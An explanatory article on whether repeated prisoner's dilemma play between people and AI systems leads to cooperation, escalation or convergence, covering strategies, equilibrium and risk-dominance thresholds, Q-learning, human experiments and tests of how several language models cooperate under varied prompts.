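# Does repeated interaction between people and AI lead to cooperation, escalation or convergence?

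## What does it mean for people and AI to coevolve through repeated interaction?

In human-AI coevolution, people and AI systems change in response to one another over many encounters. Biologists use the word coevolution for species that shape each other's evolution. For example, a plant evolves a poison, an insect that eats the plant evolves a tolerance for it, and the plant comes under pressure to produce a stronger one. People and AI systems change mostly through learning rather than genetics. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Coevolution*, take recommendation systems as their main case. A company trains the system on users' choices, the system influences what users choose next, and those choices feed the next round of training.

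A smaller version of this loop involves one person and one AI system. They repeatedly bargain, play or work together, and each may adjust to what the other did before. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide, can help us study how the two will end up behaving.

### A proposal with three outcomes

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), writing in *Serious Games*, suggest that repeated interaction between people and AI may create "cognitive coevolution", in which each side's decisions influence how the other adapts. The result, they say, could be "cooperative equilibrium, competitive escalation, or convergence based on memory capacity and reward structures". They draw this claim from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. It is one of three models they examine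 from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof do not work out which memory capacity or rewards would lead to which outcome. In the Google DeepMind experiment they cite in support, two AI players cooperated or competed with each other depending on the context, and no people took part. A revised version of the paper keeps the claim and adds a computer simulation, whose results depend on the trait values the user enters.

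They also define none of the three outcomes. "Convergence" is the hardest to pin down. In their introduction, they use "convergent evolution" for the spread of successful strategies through a population, but in their abstract they ask what would happen if humans and AI "converge in future", which sounds more like a merger of the two. Neither is a result that an experimenter could look for in a series of games between a person and a machine. Without definitions, almost any long interaction would count as one of the three outcomes. Describing the game first makes them easier to define.

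### The game and three ways to play it

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the usual textbook payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (5, for defecting on a cooperator), R (3, for mutual cooperation), P (1, for mutual defection) and S (0, for cooperating with a defector). Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. The same problem arises in any game with T > R > P > S.

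Repetition changes the problem because a move can now depend on earlier moves. A strategy is a rule that tells a player what to do after every possible history of play. Three strategies turn up throughout the literature:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects for ever.
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0. It also starts by cooperating.

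Any two of them cooperate in every round when paired, so an observer cannot tell them apart unless one makes a mistake. In each pair below, the first-named player intends to cooperate in round 2 but defects by accident, and afterwards both players follow their rules exactly. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the first letter is the first-named player's move.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Long-run average per round |
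|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 2.5 each |
| Tit-for-tat and grim trigger | CC | DC | CD | DD | DD | DD | 1 each |
| Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | CD | DD | DC | CD | 2 each |
| Win-stay, lose-shift and grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | CD | DD | CD | 0.5 and 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift with itself | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | 3 each |

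In the bottom row, the player who slipped earned 5 and so defects again, while the other player earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch, so cooperation is back by round 4. The same rule does badly against grim trigger, because it returns to cooperation every second round and earns 0 each time.

These strategies all have a short memory length, which is the number of past rounds a choice can depend on. Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift need only the last round. Grim trigger responds to any past defection, but it also needs only the last round, because if a defection occurred earlier, its own move in that round was already a defection.

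None of the strategies learns anything, either. Tit-for-tat reacts to every move its partner makes, but its rule is the same in round 1,000 as in round 1. An AI system can likewise look highly responsive without changing at all.

### The future, and what counts as an equilibrium

How much a player should care about later rounds depends on how likely those rounds are. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the current one, and the expected length of a game is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used δ = 0.8 after every round in a laboratory experiment with 234 people, most of whom played against the language model GPT-5.2. Games lasted five rounds on average, but players could not plan to defect in the last round because they did not know which round it would be.

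A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation would get 0 per round instead of 1. Two players who cooperate unconditionally are not in equilibrium, because either could switch to defection and get 5 every round. Two grim-trigger players also cooperate every round, but a player who defected would lose all future cooperation. They are in equilibrium if δ is high enough for that loss to outweigh the gain from defecting.

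The same payoffs and the same δ can thus support either lasting cooperation or lasting defection, and the theory does not predict which will occur. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats this as a major problem for any account of how people and AI come to act together. It adds that people playing each other can assume they have roughly the same kind of mind, with beliefs and desires, but that this assumption does not carry over to an AI partner. This matters because, as Anwar and Georgalos point out, the equilibrium a pair reaches depends on what each player expects the other to do.

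### Outcomes that an experiment could find

A cooperative equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game in which both sides keep cooperating. To test for one, the experimenter checks that mutual cooperation stays high over many rounds, and then that neither side could have earned more with a different strategy. The second check is easy to run against the AI, because a scripted player can defect and the experimenter can see whether it earns more by doing so. It is harder to know how a person would have responded to a defection that never happened. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge this limit in their own estimates. Where cooperation was very high, few games included a defection, so they could not cleanly distinguish people who would cooperate regardless from people who would have retaliated.

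Escalation occurs when each side's hostile or costly move makes a stronger one by the other more likely. An experimenter would test for this effect in both directions and check whether the moves become more severe. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, defection comes in only one strength, so escalation can appear only as defections that become more frequent or last longer. Two players who defect in every round are not escalating. In the table above, tit-for-tat and grim trigger reach mutual defection by round 4, and the conflict does not worsen after that.

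Convergence can mean that behaviour settles, so that it stops changing or repeats the same cycle. It can also mean that the two sides' strategies, judgements or language become more similar. Either can occur without the other. When win-stay, lose-shift plays grim trigger, they settle into a two-round cycle but remain completely different strategies, and one earns six times as much as the other. Conversely, a person might pick up a chatbot's turns of phrase while the company trains later versions of the chatbot on text by such people. Their vocabularies could become more similar each year while both keep changing.

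Under these definitions, the three outcomes can overlap. A pair that settles into stable cooperation has both cooperated and converged (in the first sense). An escalating conflict also converges in this sense if it reaches a ceiling. It therefore makes more sense to ask about each outcome separately than to ask which of the three a pair has reached.

### What changes in a person

According to *Patients with basal ganglia damage show preserved learning in an economic game*, two learning rules are enough to explain how people learn in a wide range of economic games. The first is learning from rewards, where a person repeats choices that paid well and drops those that paid badly. The second is learning from beliefs, where the person estimates what the partner will do and chooses the best reply.

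The belief rule has a simple form in fictitious play, one of the models that *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* compares with people's choices. The player estimates how likely the partner is to make a given move and adjusts that estimate slightly after each round. If a person puts the chance of cooperation at 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.2, and sees the partner cooperate (counted as 1), the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

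Which rule dominates depends partly on age. *Learning to adaptively cooperate through social interactions during childhood and adolescence* found that younger children relied mainly on the rewards they had received, while a belief model better explained the behavior of participants aged 9 to 17.

In the prisoner's dilemma, though, a belief about the partner's next move does not give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is larger for every p. A player who only predicts the next move and responds to it will therefore defect, even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. To have a selfish reason to cooperate, a player must believe that the partner's strategy is to treat them worse later if they defect now. Forming that belief takes some testing, and a player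 who never defects may never learn how the partner would respond to defection.

People can learn all this fairly quickly. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, participants played seven games in sessions that averaged less than 40 minutes. Among the 54 who faced the AI without being able to chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

### What changes in an AI

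An AI system can adapt through several channels, and they work at very different speeds.

| What changes | When | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The history in the model's context | After every move or message | Until the conversation ends or someone resets it |
| A stored memory, such as notes on past sessions | Within or between sessions | Until the system or the user overwrites it |
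| The model's weights | During training | Until further training |
| The model itself, when a retrained one replaces it | At each release | Until the next release |

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary use, the weights don't change. The model can still respond differently as a conversation goes on because its input includes the earlier exchanges. Stored memory extends this across sessions by adding information from past sessions to the input. Both mechanisms can change responses quickly, but only if someone has enabled them.

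*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows how a fast and a slow channel can work together. The researchers first train a model on 200,000 recorded 100-round games between random players to predict how such games continue. The system then uses the model to play, and in each phase the researchers add 20,000 new games to the old ones and retrain the model. During a game, the system chooses its moves by simulating the next 15 rounds with the model. It can therefore respond to a new partner at once, but the way it predicts changes only between phases. Programs played all the training games, so the study doesn't show whether a person would keep up with such a partner.

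Replacing a model is slower still, and any one person usually has little influence on it. A company retrains on data from many users, so the new model each user gets mostly reflects other people's behaviour. Outsiders often cannot see this happen. Pedreschi and colleagues note that researchers have no information about how often online platforms retrain their recommendation systems.

### One step of Q-learning

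Some AI players update after every round, and most research on learning algorithms in repeated games uses one called Q-learning. It keeps a running estimate, Q, of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. If each player has two possible actions and the situation is just what both players did last round, there are four situations, so the algorithm stores everything it has learned about the game in eight numbers.

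The basic idea is the reward rule again. In the simple form that *Differential effects of reward and punishment in decision making under uncertainty* applies to human choices, the new estimate is the old estimate plus a fraction α of the surprise, where the surprise is the reward received minus the reward expected. Full Q-learning adds the value of the situation in which the player now finds itself:

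Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken, r is the reward, and s′ is the new situation. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s′. The learning rate α and the discount factor γ both lie between 0 and 1. Like the continuation probability, the discount factor sets how much the future counts.

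Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both players cooperated last round, and the algorithm's estimate for defecting in that situation is 20. It defects while its partner cooperates, and it earns 5, the highest payoff in the game. Its best estimate for the new situation, in which it has just exploited its partner, is 12. The bracket is therefore 5 + 0.9 × 12 − 20 = −4.2, and the new estimate for defecting is 20 + 0.1 × (−4.2) = 19.58. The estimate fell despite the high payoff because the algorithm had learned from past experience to place a low value on the situation that follows. A learner using the simple rule, with an estimate of 2 for defecting, would have raised it to 2.3 after the same payoff.

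The algorithm learns in small steps. With α = 0.1 and an unchanging target, it needs about seven visits to the same situation to close half the gap between its estimate and the true value. That is more rounds than an average game lasted in the experiment with δ = 0.8. A Q-learner with no prior training would hardly have begun to adapt before the other player had formed an opinion of it and moved on.

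A partner who also learns creates a further difficulty. Q-learning is mathematically guaranteed to find the best way to act if the environment keeps the same rules and the algorithm keeps trying every action. A person who is changing strategy breaks the first condition, so the algorithm's estimates may reflect how that person used to play.

### A test for two-sided adaptation

Yoder (2025), in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*, returns to the definition of coevolution that the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed in 1980. A trait in one population changes in response to a trait in a second population, which then evolves in response to that change. The second change can come later, but it must be a response to the first. Biologists have found this surprisingly hard to document in the wild, even in textbook cases. For example, researchers measured natural selection on the milkweed's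 chemical defences in 2005, but no one measured selection on the monarch butterfly's ability to cope with them until 2021.

Under this definition, a study shows that people and AI coevolved only if it meets three conditions. The person's way of playing must have changed because of what the AI did. The AI's way of playing must have changed because of what people did, in a way that changed the person's best reply. And at least one of these changes must have been a response to the other.

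When a person learns to interact with a fixed AI, only the person adapts, so the two do not coevolve. The person may improve a great deal, but the best strategy against the AI stays the same throughout. This one-sided adaptation settles into stable behaviour much more easily than learning on both sides, where each learner keeps changing the other's best strategy. Stable behaviour between a person and a fixed model is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the model learns too.

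The experiment by Anwar and Georgalos is a clear case of people carrying experience from one game to the next while the AI does not. Anwar and Georgalos used a single dated version of GPT-5.2 throughout. It could read the history of the game in progress, but they reset it before each new game and did not tell it that there were others. In the games without chat, the AI opened with cooperation 98 to 100% of the time from beginning to end, so a change in how it opened cannot explain the rise in joint cooperation from 34% to 52%.

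Within a single game, it is less clear whether the AI adapts. A model that reads the history could infer what sort of player it faces and respond differently to a defection in round 40 than to the same defection in round 4. If this person's play caused the difference, the AI has adapted, even though its weights haven't changed. An AI that always responds to the same recent moves in the same way is only following a rule. In this experiment, tit-for-tat best described the AI's play in every treatment, which suggests it was following a rule, although games of about five rounds leave little time for other behavior to appear.

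The board game Go provides a longer example. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, researchers used another AI to find a weakness in programs of AlphaGo's strength and taught amateurs to win by exploiting it. *Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) presents this as human-AI coevolution through counter-adaptation. The case shows people changing in response to machines, but to pass the test it would also need a program to train on those defeats and learn to counter the amateurs' trick.

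The length of a study also matters. *Socioduality* (2026) cautions against reducing coevolution to a bounded exchange between two parties, since such an exchange need not cause lasting change. If a person and a chatbot adjust their tone to each other during a chat but neither keeps the change, this would look like coevolution in a study lasting an afternoon but not in one lasting a year. To study the longer loop through retraining, Pedreschi and colleagues ask for records of what the system recommended in each cycle, how users reacted, and how the company retrained it on those reactions. Researchers need all of these records to trace causes in both directions.

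Time-shift experiments from biology would also transfer well to the study of people and AI. Biologists test hosts against parasites from the present and earlier generations to see whether each side has been adapting to the other. The AI half of such an experiment is unusually easy, because a laboratory can store a model exactly as it was and have it play against current users a year later. People can't be stored, so the nearest substitute is a group of newcomers who have never used the system, or a careful record of how the same people played before they first used it.

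## When do the rewards make cooperation worth keeping?

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against grim trigger earns 2 points more than by cooperating in that round, and 2 points less in every later round. The payoffs determine how high δ must be for the later losses to outweigh the gain.

### The lowest δ that can sustain cooperation

If both players use grim trigger and keep cooperating, each earns R in the first round. A second round follows with probability δ, a third with probability δ², and so on, so the expected total is

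R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects in the first round earns T once. The partner defects from then on, and the best reply is to defect as well, for P in each round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is an equilibrium if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting is worth 9. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because the expected number of remaining rounds is always the same. No harsher punishment is possible, because a player who always defects gets at least P whatever the partner does. So below the threshold, no equilibrium has both sides cooperating in every round.

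In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, the payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, which lowers the threshold to 7/20 = 0.35.

### Allowing for doubt about the partner

The calculation so far assumes the partner is certain to use grim trigger. A real player has to consider that the partner may defect instead. The next table gives the row player's expected totals with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.55, just above the threshold.

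| | Partner uses grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 6.67 | 1.22 |
| **Always defect** | 6.22 | 2.22 |

Grim trigger earns 0.44 more than defection if the partner is cooperative and 1 less if the partner is a defector. A player who thinks the two types are equally likely therefore does better by defecting, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Grim trigger is the better choice only if the player is at least 69% sure that the partner is cooperative.

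Game theorists call a strategy risk-dominant if it is the better choice when the partner is equally likely to play either of the two strategies. For grim trigger, this requires

½ · R/(1 − δ) + ½ · [S + δP/(1 − δ)] ≥ ½ · [T + δP/(1 − δ)] + ½ · P/(1 − δ)

The two terms in δP cancel. Multiplying the rest by 2(1 − δ) gives R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S), which rearranges to

δ ≥ δ* = (T + P − R − S) / (T − S)

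For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ* is 3/5 = 0.6. For 37, 30, 17 and 0, it is 24/37, or about 0.65. The second game has a lower threshold for equilibrium but a higher one for risk dominance. The difference comes from S, the payoff for cooperating alone, which is missing from the equilibrium formula. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, regard this omission as the older threshold's main defect, because the threshold stays the same however badly a lone cooperator does.

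The same comparison shows how sure of the partner a player has to be at other values of δ:

| δ | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 37, 30, 17, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No degree of confidence is enough | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 74% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 13% |

When games are likely to be long, even a suspicious player has good reason to try cooperation, because a betrayal means one bad round while success brings better rewards over many rounds. This holds only if the partner either defects from the start or keeps cooperating. A partner who cooperates for a while and then defects would make trying cooperation less attractive.

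### Why the theory permits cooperation without predicting it

Lasting defection is still possible above either threshold, and patience adds many more equilibria. By the folk theorem, if δ is close enough to 1, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than P can arise in some equilibrium.

Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose one player defects in every fourth round while the other always cooperates, and each will defect forever if the other departs from the pattern. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 3.5 per round and the second 2.25. At δ = 0.8, the second player still does better by accepting this than by starting permanent mutual defection, which yields 1 per round.

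The theorem can therefore explain almost any pattern after the fact. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette quote Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, who proved a well-known version of the theorem, as complaining that "the theory does not make sharp predictions". Risk dominance is meant to predict which equilibrium people will choose, but it adds an assumption about how they deal with uncertainty, and that assumption needs testing.

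### How people respond to the two thresholds

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found significantly less opportunism when further rounds were likely. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled the data from many such experiments. People cooperated more where cooperation could be an equilibrium, but they did not always cooperate there. They cooperated less when the payoffs and the probability of another round (δ) meant that cooperating required more confidence in the partner.

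*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and pairs of Q-learning algorithms cooperate in twelve games. All twelve set T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, but they vary the reward for mutual cooperation (R) and the continuation probability (δ). The researchers recruited 240 people for the four games with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.9, and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments. Each cell below gives the percentage of cooperative choices by people, then by algorithms.

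| R | Equilibrium threshold | δ* | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 8 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 36 / 9 | 52 / 38 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 21 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 80 / 39 | 83 / 55 |
| 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 45 / 3 | 68 / 31 | 89 / 66 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated in only 8% of rounds in the one game where cooperation was not an equilibrium. In the two games that passed the first threshold but not the second (R = 32 with δ = 0.75, and R = 40 with δ = 0.5), they cooperated in about 20%. In the other nine games, which passed both, the rate ranged from 36% to 89%. Both thresholds help predict cooperation, but passing them doesn't guarantee it. With R = 32 and δ = 0.9, for example, cooperation was risk-dominant and people still defected in most rounds.

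In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiment, cooperation fell to low levels as people gained experience of games in which it could not be an equilibrium. Where it could be one, experienced players did not always cooperate, even when cooperation was risk dominant. Averaging cooperation over a whole session can hide these trends.

### What learning algorithms do with the same rewards

The Q-learners also cooperated more as R and δ rose, although they needed stronger incentives than people did. People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The difference was largest at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated in 60% of rounds and the Q-learners almost never did.

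One likely reason is that a Q-learner has to discover cooperation by trying moves at random, whereas a person can guess that a partner would also prefer 40 to 25 and make the first move. While the Q-learner's partner is mostly defecting, each attempt at cooperation earns it 12 instead of 25. Kasberger and colleagues point out that people can also infer one another's intentions and arrive with a lifetime of practice, while the algorithms start from scratch.

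How often the algorithms cooperate depends heavily on how much they explore at random during training. At R = 40, far more exploration lowered their cooperation from 39% to about 20% when δ was 0.9, but raised it from 55% to about 85%, slightly above the human rate, when δ was 0.95. So whether algorithms cooperate less than people depends on the algorithm and its settings.

People and the algorithms also cooperated in different ways. In the four games with high R and δ, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their close variants accounted for 83 to 95% of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues estimated for people. The algorithms often learned win-stay, lose-shift, which people did not use in these games. At R = 48, most of the algorithms learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round.

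Two players with this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so at R = 48 they earn an average of 36.5 instead of the 48 they would get from steady cooperation. The rule can emerge when both algorithms are stuck in mutual defection. If their estimates for defecting drop below their untested estimates for cooperating at about the same time, both cooperate and earn more than the 25 they got from mutual defection. They learn that cooperation is a good move after mutual defection, but not that it is also a good move after mutual cooperation. This rule became more common when δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which is why the algorithms' cooperation at R = 48 fell from 66% to 60% when future rewards became more important.

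These results come from pairs that trained together until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds or they had played a billion rounds in total. When Kasberger and colleagues instead kept reshuffling partners within groups of ten, the alternating rule disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. An AI system that meets many different people is closer to the reshuffled setup, although neither setup had people playing against algorithms.

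### People playing against algorithms

Blonski and colleagues had people play against algorithms in an online experiment with 1,847 participants. The payoffs were 120, 90, 40 and 0, which give an equilibrium threshold of 0.375 and a δ* of about 0.58. Each participant played ten games at a single δ of 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85. Cooperation was a possible equilibrium at all three values but risk-dominant only at 0.85.

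Each participant played one of three kinds of opponent and knew which kind it was. Some played other participants. Some played an imitator, an algorithm that copied the choices the first group had made in similar situations. The rest played an optimiser, a reinforcement learner trained against the imitator to earn as much as possible. The table shows how often people opened a game by cooperating, excluding their first three games.

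| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Optimiser | 10% | 8% | 57% |

The imitator behaved much like a person, so cooperation fell from the first row to the second mostly because people knew they were facing a machine. This tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the same game is called the machine penalty. It appeared at every δ, so changing the rewards did not remove it.

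The optimiser never opened with cooperation at the two lower values of δ and always did at 0.85. It reached the same answer as the formula for δ* without being given it, by learning what earned the most against human-like players. Blonski and colleagues take this as strong support for the threshold. But they tested nothing between 0.55 and 0.85, so the result fits any threshold in that range equally well.

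People took several games to adjust. In their first game, more than half opened with cooperation against every type of opponent. By the tenth, those playing the optimiser at a low δ had almost stopped doing so. The optimiser had finished learning beforehand, so only the people adapted, and its objective shaped what they learned to do.

A cooperative optimiser did not make everyone cooperate, either. At δ = 0.85, people earned an average of 87 points a round against it, compared with 70 against each other, while the optimiser earned only 56. Many people had evidently found they could exploit it. Mutual cooperation would have given each side 90 points, so this was not a cooperative equilibrium, even though the rewards were well above both thresholds.

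### Do language models respond to the rewards?

Early evidence suggested that language models do not adjust their cooperation to the incentives. In 2023, Kasberger and colleagues found that the cooperation rate of a version of GPT-3.5 did not respond to R or δ. According to Anwar and Georgalos's review of earlier work, GPT-4 was also insensitive to δ and tended not to forgive a single defection.

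Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested models in more detail in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They described one situation at a time and asked for a move, rather than having models play whole games, and used the neutral labels L and R for cooperation and defection. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. This showed them the model's whole strategy, including how it would respond in situations that two cooperative players would never reach. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 when the prompt said only that the game would last "several rounds".

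| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After it cooperated alone | After it defected alone | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

All five models are cooperative, but they react differently once a player defects. GPT-4o plays grim trigger. Claude defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected, a rule known as Forgiver. In an endless game, each of the five strategies forms a cooperative equilibrium with a copy of itself. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies still do.

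Forgiver shows why such a small change can matter. Against a player who always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. If the game has any chance of ending, the defector can expect to earn more than a cooperator, because the 5 comes first. At δ = 0.99, the defector expects only about one point more than the cooperator's 300. At δ = 0.5, the defector expects 7.3 points and a cooperator 6.

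Pal and colleagues then told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, using 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The 50% probability puts δ at 0.5, which is on the equilibrium threshold and below δ*. Claude's strategy stayed the same throughout. Llama switched to something very close to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, but the size of the probability made almost no difference. Gemini reacted most, opening with cooperation 49 times out of 50 at the lowest probability and 10 times at the highest. GPT-5 kept cooperating at the start but became less likely to return to cooperation after defecting alone, doing so 43 times at the lowest probability and 9 at the highest.

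Gemini and GPT-5 changed their strategies in the direction theory predicts, but none of their strategies in this test was an equilibrium. Llama barely responded to δ but was in a cooperative equilibrium every time, because grim trigger is one at all four values tested. A model can therefore be in equilibrium without adjusting to how much the future matters, and a test at a single δ would not reveal this.

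Pal and colleagues set R at 10, S at 0, T at 10 + x and P at x. Raising x makes defection more tempting and mutual defection less bad, and the equilibrium threshold is x/10. Claude kept to Forgiver from x = 0 to x = 9. Gemini cooperated on its opening move 46 times out of 50 at x = 1 and 5 times at x = 9, though the decline was not steady. GPT-4o became unforgiving once x reached 2. GPT-5 grew less forgiving as x rose, while Llama's replies varied without a clear pattern.

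When the prompt described the last two rounds instead of one, most of the models still cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation, regardless of what had happened in the round before it. Claude did not cooperate if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier. Llama became more tolerant and defected only after its partner had exploited it twice in a row. In a practically endless game, the strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were still cooperative equilibria, but those of Gemini and Llama no longer were.

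Pal and colleagues also had the models play ten-round games against one another. When the games had a known end, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, although defecting there gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. The other models may have been cooperating out of habit rather than weighing the value of future rounds.

The strongest effects came from adding a single sentence to the prompt. The table shows first-round cooperation out of 50.

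| Model | No added sentence | "Maximize your own number of points." | "Try to get more points than the other agent." | "Think about fair outcomes." |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Gemini | 41 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Llama | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models defected after every outcome, although GPT-5 and Llama still cooperated in the first round a few times. When told to "be a saint", four models cooperated unconditionally and Llama used the Forgiver strategy. These instructions did not change the payoffs, but they changed behaviour far more than raising the stopping probability from 1% to 50% did.

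There is less evidence on newer models. GPT-5.2 played against people in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, but always at δ = 0.8, so the results can't show whether it responds to how long the game is likely to last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models across providers and generations. The divergence on cooperation reported in its title is a reason not to assume that a newer model will cooperate as these five did.

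### Two meanings of "reward structure"

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof say that the outcome depends on "reward structures", which could mean either the payoffs of the game (T, R, P and S in the formulas) or whatever the AI's training or instructions lead it to pursue. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that the two are the same, so that each player wants as many points as possible over the whole game.

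The Q-learners' rewards are the game's payoffs, and their discount factor equals δ. Blonski and colleagues' imitator faced the same payoffs as the optimiser, but its task was to copy people, so it often opened with cooperation at δ = 0.4, while the optimiser never did. Someone who knew only the payoff table could not have predicted which of the two they would face.

The gap can be wider with a language model, because the points in the prompt do not change its weights and it gains nothing by earning them. The points are part of a description, and the model's reply depends on its earlier training and the rest of the prompt. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection*, the basic prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points over all rounds. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" gave the models no new information about the game, but three of the five stopped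 cooperating in the first round, even though they would have earned more in a long game by cooperating with copies of themselves that had only the basic prompt.

The instruction "Try to get more points than the other agent" changes the goal. A player who cares only about the difference in points gets zero from both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they have nothing to lose if cooperation ends.

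The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) told open-weight models to maximise their points over 100 rounds, but also told them that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy. If a model cooperates under this prompt, it may be responding to the payoffs, or it may be imitating how it expects a person to behave.

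Researchers can also misjudge what a model has been told about the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and let the players exchange messages. Its first version assumed that the models knew the maximum number of rounds, and scored their cooperation against a fully rational player, who would defect from the start if they knew the maximum. But the prompts had never mentioned one. The models' cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The revised version withdraws the comparison and treats this cooperation as consistent with equilibrium play by anyone who expects the game to continue.

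## Does more memory help cooperation or undermine it?

When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to language models instead of only the last one, the strategies of Gemini and Llama stopped being cooperative equilibria, although the payoffs were the same. The theory of repeated games gives reasons why more memory could either help cooperation or undermine it.

### Why reciprocity needs one remembered round

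If neither player remembers anything, neither can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Defection therefore goes unpunished, however high δ is, and the repeated game is just a series of single games.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this with 368 students in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*. Each student played 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in a group of eight, with partners randomly reassigned every round. Partners were anonymous, so players could connect a partner with earlier rounds only through the screen, which showed how the two of them had played in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings, a number fixed for each group. Without any history, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10%. With one to four meetings shown, it dipped at first and later rose above 50%.

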